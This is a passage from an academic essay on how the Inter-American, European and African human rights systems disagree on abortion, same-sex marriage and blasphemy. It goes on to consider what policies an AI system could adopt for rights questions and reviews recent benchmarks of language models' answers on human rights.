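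Defenders of the rule could say that *Artavia Murillo* settles whose rights it protects, since the Court held there that an embryo is not a person under the Convention. If only the woman is a person, only she can invoke the rule. But Article 29(b) also covers rights recognised by national law, and El Salvador's Constitution recognises a human being as a person from conception. The Maputo Protocol avoids this difficulty because Article 31, unlike the other two clauses, specifies whose rights it protects. It preserves only what is more favourable to *women's* rights.

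Another reply is that human rights protect people against the state, so judges should favour whoever is resisting state power. This would usually help the woman who faces prosecution for an abortion and the speaker who faces a fine. It works less well when states also have positive obligations. Suppose the man who urges landlords to turn away black tenants lives in Peru. He claims freedom of expression under Article 13 of the American Convention, while the tenants invoke the rule against incitement to discrimination under Article 20 of the Covenant. Both treaties bind Peru, and both claims are against it.

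### Proportionality as a second step

The most favourable rule cannot choose between two rights-holders, so the most developed reply adds proportionality as a second step. Judges would use the most favourable norm to define each person's right, then ask whether restricting one person's right is necessary and proportionate to the gain for the other person. All three courts already use some version of this test, and the African Court took its version partly from *Handyside*.

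Weighing competing interests works well when one clearly outweighs the other. In *Artavia Murillo*, the Inter-American Court found that Costa Rica's ban on in vitro fertilisation severely affected couples who could not otherwise have children, while giving embryos only slight protection, partly because embryos are also lost in natural pregnancies. The ECOWAS Court could likewise reject a death sentence for blasphemy without deciding how much respect religious feelings deserve.

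The test settles little by itself in closer cases. In *Otto-Preminger-Institut*, the European Commission and the European Court disagreed about the same film. The Grand Chamber divided eleven to six over Ireland's abortion law and ten to seven over Perinçek's conviction. In each case the judges agreed on the method but gave different weight to moral opinion, offence or history. The most favourable rule cannot determine how much weight these should have.

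A court applying proportionality can sometimes find a measure that respects both rights. Peru could let the tenants sue the man for damages without banning his speech in advance or imprisoning him. Article 20 requires a prohibition by law, which need not be criminal, and Article 13 allows proportionate liability after publication. Legislatures can also compromise on the time limits and permitted grounds for abortion. But when a woman asks to end a particular pregnancy and the state refuses in order to protect the foetus, the judge has to decide for one side.

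## What an AI system could take from the case law

The developer of an AI system has to decide how it should answer users when the regional courts disagree. Four policies are open:

- a uniform standard, one rights answer for users everywhere, taken from the court that gives the person most protection
- a uniform minimum, limited to what all three systems accept
- a jurisdiction-relative standard, which varies with the law binding where the user is or the act occurs
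- a report of the disagreement that endorses no side

Developers do not clearly choose between these in their own documents, judging by Kolt and colleagues' survey. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, requires them to comply with applicable laws. Google's usage policies forbid people to use its systems to break the law. Anthropic based some principles in its first, 2023 constitution for its model Claude on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but the 2026 revision does not incorporate legal texts in this way. Kolt and colleagues mention no rule in any of these documents for cases where a local law violates a human right or two courts interpret the same right differently. They also note that developers do not publish the details of how law shapes widely used systems.

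### Do same-sex couples have a human right to marry?

If users in San José, Warsaw and Kampala all put this question to a chatbot, it would give these answers:

| Policy | San José | Warsaw | Kampala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most protective court | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Common minimum | No common answer | No common answer | No common answer |
| Jurisdiction-relative | Yes, and couples can marry there | No, but the state must give couples some legal recognition | National law forbids it; no African body has ruled |
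| Reported disagreement | The Inter-American Court says yes in an advisory opinion, the European Court says no, and the African bodies have not decided | The same | The same |

If an AI system told users everywhere that same-sex couples have a right to marry, its statement of the law would be wrong in Warsaw and unsupported in Kampala. The developer would be imposing one region's law, drawn from the advisory opinion OC-24/17, on people whose governments never accepted the Inter-American Court. The case for giving that answer everywhere is that the opinion's equality argument is not specific to the Americas. A woman in Kampala has the same interest in marrying her female partner as a woman in San José, and her government should not be able to change an AI system's account of her rights by passing a statute. The system could avoid misstating the law by saying that same-sex couples *should*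 have the right, but that would be a moral opinion and would need better support than a citation to the court.

A common minimum is much harder to attack as foreign. All three systems condemn violence based on sexual orientation, though the African system has done so only in a resolution. They share no position on marriage, so the chatbot would have nothing to tell any of the three users about it. The least active system would also set the limit for everyone. A same-sex couple in San José would not be told that they can already marry, because the African bodies have not ruled on the question.

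Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, propose a different kind of minimum, in which developers fix a floor of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness and let systems adapt to local values only above it. They justify the floor by external benchmarks, such as whether a claim is true, rather than by popular acceptance. LGBT acceptance is one of their hard cases. By their count, majorities reject it in countries that together have well over two billion adults, so a system that followed local opinion might have to treat same-sex attraction as an illness. Their floor rules this out because it is false that same-sex attraction is an illness.

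It is less clear that Kazeev and Phan's floor settles the marriage question. Under their test, a dispute is open to local variation if no external benchmark makes one side correct and both sides respect the floor. Whether a state must open marriage to same-sex couples looks like such a dispute, but they say that no neutral option exists on LGBT acceptance. To get a firm answer on marriage, they would need to add a principle of equality to the floor, which would make it easier for critics to object that the floor reflects one culture's values.

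A jurisdiction-relative answer suits people who want to know what they can legally do. It also draws on rules made by public institutions instead of a company, an advantage that Kolt and colleagues stress for democracies. An answer that left out Ugandan law could endanger the user in Kampala. Uganda's constitution has prohibited same-sex marriage since 2005, and the Anti-Homosexuality Act of 2023 punishes same-sex acts with life imprisonment and "aggravated" cases, which include repeat offences, with death.

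The main danger of this policy is that the system could repeat a repressive law as if it settled what her human rights are. The African Charter also binds Uganda, and the bodies that interpret the Charter have not decided whether it permits such a law. An accurate local answer therefore has to cover both the statute and the treaty.

The 2023 Act also punishes "promotion" of homosexuality, so a government might demand that a chatbot leave out foreign rulings. Kazeev and Phan would let developers obey a legal duty to omit information, provided they read the duty as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission where they can. They would not let a system assert something false. A chatbot in Kampala could then say that the law restricts its answer, but it could not claim that no court supports same-sex marriage.

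Reporting the disagreement is the most accurate response to a question about human rights in general, but it can also turn into evasion. *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (Javed, Yanni and colleagues, 2026) counts an answer as hedging if it brings in an opposing view, even one that it plays down. It does not count factual context about how a country protects the right in law or practice. For example, telling a user that the European Court does not require states to allow same-sex marriage gives her information about the law, whereas listing arguments against same-sex marriage invites her to doubt her claim.

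For a question like this one, the last two policies work best together. The chatbot could explain Ugandan law and the risk she runs to the user in Kampala. It could also tell her that no African body has ruled on whether the Charter allows that law, and that courts elsewhere disagree about marriage.

### Finding the right jurisdiction

A system that varies its answers has to work out whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues list several candidates: the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, or where the developer, deployer, user or affected people are. They leave open whether legislators, courts, developers or users should choose.

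Kolt and colleagues suggest that a system could identify the relevant jurisdiction from location data, information about the user or deployer, and contracts that name a jurisdiction. It could then consult regularly updated databases of each country's law, or follow jurisdictional rules in its system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer gives a model. They want researchers to test whether systems identify the right jurisdiction, and outsiders to be able to see which body of law a developer has chosen.

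Relying on the user's location should work well for rules such as the minimum age for marriage. For human rights, it can mislead, because the claim is against a particular state, which may not be the one the user is in. A Ugandan student in Warsaw who asks whether she could marry her girlfriend at home needs an answer about Uganda. Kazeev and Phan recommend asking a clarifying question when a user leaves out such context, which is simpler and more reliable than guessing from an internet address.

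A database also cannot answer legal questions that the courts have not settled. An entry on Poland would have to record that its highest courts have issued contradictory rulings on same-sex marriages performed in other EU countries, and that EU law supports registering them.

Kolt and colleagues accept that a well-designed system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other unjust laws harder, because a system that chooses which laws to follow could weaken the rule that law applies equally to everyone. One response they mention is to align systems with universal human rights where national law violates them. That works for slavery, which all three regional treaties prohibit, but not for marriage, because the regional courts disagree about what the right to marry requires.

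### A blasphemy rule for a worldwide platform

An AI system can describe a disagreement, but some tasks require it to make a choice. For example, a global social network company might ask it to draft a rule on posts that insult a religion. A neutral summary of the case law would not work as a rule, because a moderator reviewing a cartoon of Muhammad has to either leave it up or take it down.

The regional treaties bind states, so the company would follow them by analogy. Thais and colleagues point out that, under the non-binding UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should respect human rights throughout their operations.

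Taking the rule from the most protective court gives only part of an answer. An analogy with the Inter-American ban on prior censorship would rule out a filter that blocks insulting posts before anyone sees them. But the Inter-American Court has not decided whether a state may punish religious insult after publication, which is the closer parallel to removing a post. The drafter would need another source for that, such as the UN Human Rights Committee's non-binding comment against blasphemy laws.

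The common minimum is more useful here than it was on marriage. The European Court allows states to punish some insults to religion but does not require them to, and neither the Inter-American Court nor the ECOWAS Court has ordered a state to suppress such insults. A rule that leaves insults up but removes incitement to violence is therefore compatible with all three courts' rulings. A rule that removes gratuitous insults is also compatible with the European Court's rulings. The company still has to decide how to weigh satire against believers' feelings.

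The company could avoid applying a single rule everywhere by hiding each post only where local law forbids it. In Kano, that would mean enforcing provisions that the ECOWAS Court has ordered Nigeria to repeal or amend. A post may also have an author in Vienna, readers in Kano and a server in Ireland. If the company applied the strictest of the three laws everywhere, Austrians could read only what the Kano penal code allows. Most of Asia has no regional human rights court, so in Pakistan, where insulting Muhammad carries the death penalty, the company would have only national law and UN treaties to consult.

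A defensible draft would have these parts:

- Remove posts that incite violence or discrimination against people because of their religion, or because someone accuses them of blasphemy.
- Leave up posts that mock or reject religious doctrines and figures.
- If a valid legal order requires removal, block the post only in that country and tell users why, unless the law forbids it.
- Do not reveal the author's identity to a state that could execute him for the post.

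The third part adapts Kazeev and Phan's advice on legally required omissions. The second part is the most open to challenge, because constant insults can make life harder for a religious minority that already faces hostility, even if no single post incites anyone. A company that gave this harm more weight could restrict repeated abuse of individual believers without protecting the religion from mockery.

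### What models do when users ask about rights

Researchers have begun to measure how language models handle human rights, mostly using the Universal Declaration as their standard. Javed and colleagues wrote 23 questions on Articles 2 to 21, such as whether a group should have the right to seek asylum. They asked each question about 205 national and stateless ethnic identities, which made about 4,700 prompts for each of seven models: two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the open model Mistral-7B. An answer counted as hedging only if two judge models agreed that it was. One of the judges, GPT-4.1 Mini, was also one of the models tested.

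Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of identities, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for 10.7% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 for 2.4%. In four of the seven models, the differences in hedging between identities were statistically significant. No model hedged on slavery or torture. The models hedged most often on taking part in elections, and most often failed to affirm the right to return to one's country. Adding "given their history" to the questions increased hedging in every model.

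The study also claims that identity matters more than whether a group is stateless or in conflict, but this claim is weaker. It depends on comparing values of Cramér's V, which measures association on a scale from 0 to 1. The values for identity are mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, but with so many identities, chance alone would produce about 0.2.

Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, gave eleven models 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. They had GPT-4.1 generate the scenarios, which cover 24 articles of the Declaration, and machine-translated them into seven more languages. They scored the answers from 1 (strongly reject the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorse it).

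Most models endorsed restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5's average score was 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. Models also endorsed restrictions on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than restrictions on civil and political rights, and restrictions during natural disasters more readily than during civil unrest. Telling models to act as a defender of individual rights or of government authority changed their scores substantially.

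These scores do not show how often the models were wrong, because human rights law permits many restrictions. The scoring was also imprecise. Two human annotators gave the same score to only 56% of a sample of answers, though their scores were within one point of each other for 95%. But the variation by language is a problem for any of the four policies. Language is a poor guide to jurisdiction, since people write Spanish in both Madrid and San José, and English in both London and Kampala. A developer that wants a uniform standard may accidentally build a system that applies different ones.

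Two benchmarks from 2026 try to measure whether models reach the right answer. For Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026), in *UDHRBench*, two of the authors wrote 1,124 questions on all 30 articles of the Declaration and labelled the answers of four models. Answers counted as misaligned if they contradicted, undermined or misapplied the relevant article:

| Model | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | 42.1% |
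| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% |
| ChatGPT 5.1 | 11.2% |
| Fanar 2, from Qatar | 10.2%, with another 12.5% that refused or could not be assessed |

Raad and colleagues warn that they designed the questions as a stress test, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. The annotators agreed on 81.9% of the answers they both checked, which shows only that they applied the same standard.

The standard used to judge the models is sometimes doubtful. Grok and Gemini answered that the authorities could justifiably detain someone who had made credible public death threats. The annotators marked this answer as a violation of Article 9, but that article prohibits only arbitrary detention, and Article 5 of the European Convention expressly allows some detention to prevent an offence. Another question asked whether a government should seize indigenous burial grounds to build a hospital for 50,000 people.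 Grok's answer favoured the seizure, and Raad and colleagues criticise its reasoning for treating property as conditional. The Inter-American Court would examine whether the indigenous people had been consulted and whether the seizure threatened their survival as a people, whereas the European Court would look for a fair balance. A benchmark with one correct label per question cannot show whether a model understands that difference.

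Thais and colleagues test legal reasoning more directly with HumRightsBench, a pilot benchmark that uses UN treaties and general comments and covers only the right to water. Models read a scenario, such as a settlement without clean water, then identify the type of failure, choose the relevant rule, rank several rules by authority and relevance, and propose remedies. In May 2026 tests, overall accuracy was 57.7% for Gemini 3, 53.7% for GPT-5, 50.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 33.9% for the small open model Qwen 3.5-9B.

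Ranking rules was the hardest task, and the best model succeeded only 24% of the time. A system with this weakness might also confuse an advisory opinion with a judgment. But the pass mark was strict, and Thais and colleagues say the task needs improvement. The scores for remedies mean little, because the two people whose ratings set the pass mark agreed hardly more often than they would have by chance. Three of the nine scenarios had no expert ratings.

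None of the four studies tests whether a model knows that the regional systems disagree. Samway and colleagues come closest. They repeated part of their experiment with scenarios based on the European Convention, to check whether the pattern depended on the Declaration. Scores on the two sets of scenarios were fairly strongly correlated (0.66), but the experiment did not test whether models knew the European Court's case law. Javed and colleagues changed the people whose rights were in question and expected models to answer yes for all of them.

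To test whether a model recognises regional differences, an evaluator could ask it the marriage question about San José, Warsaw and Kampala. The model would need to distinguish an advisory opinion from a binding judgment, and a court's decision to leave the choice to states from the absence of any ruling. It would fail if it simply answered yes for all three cities.
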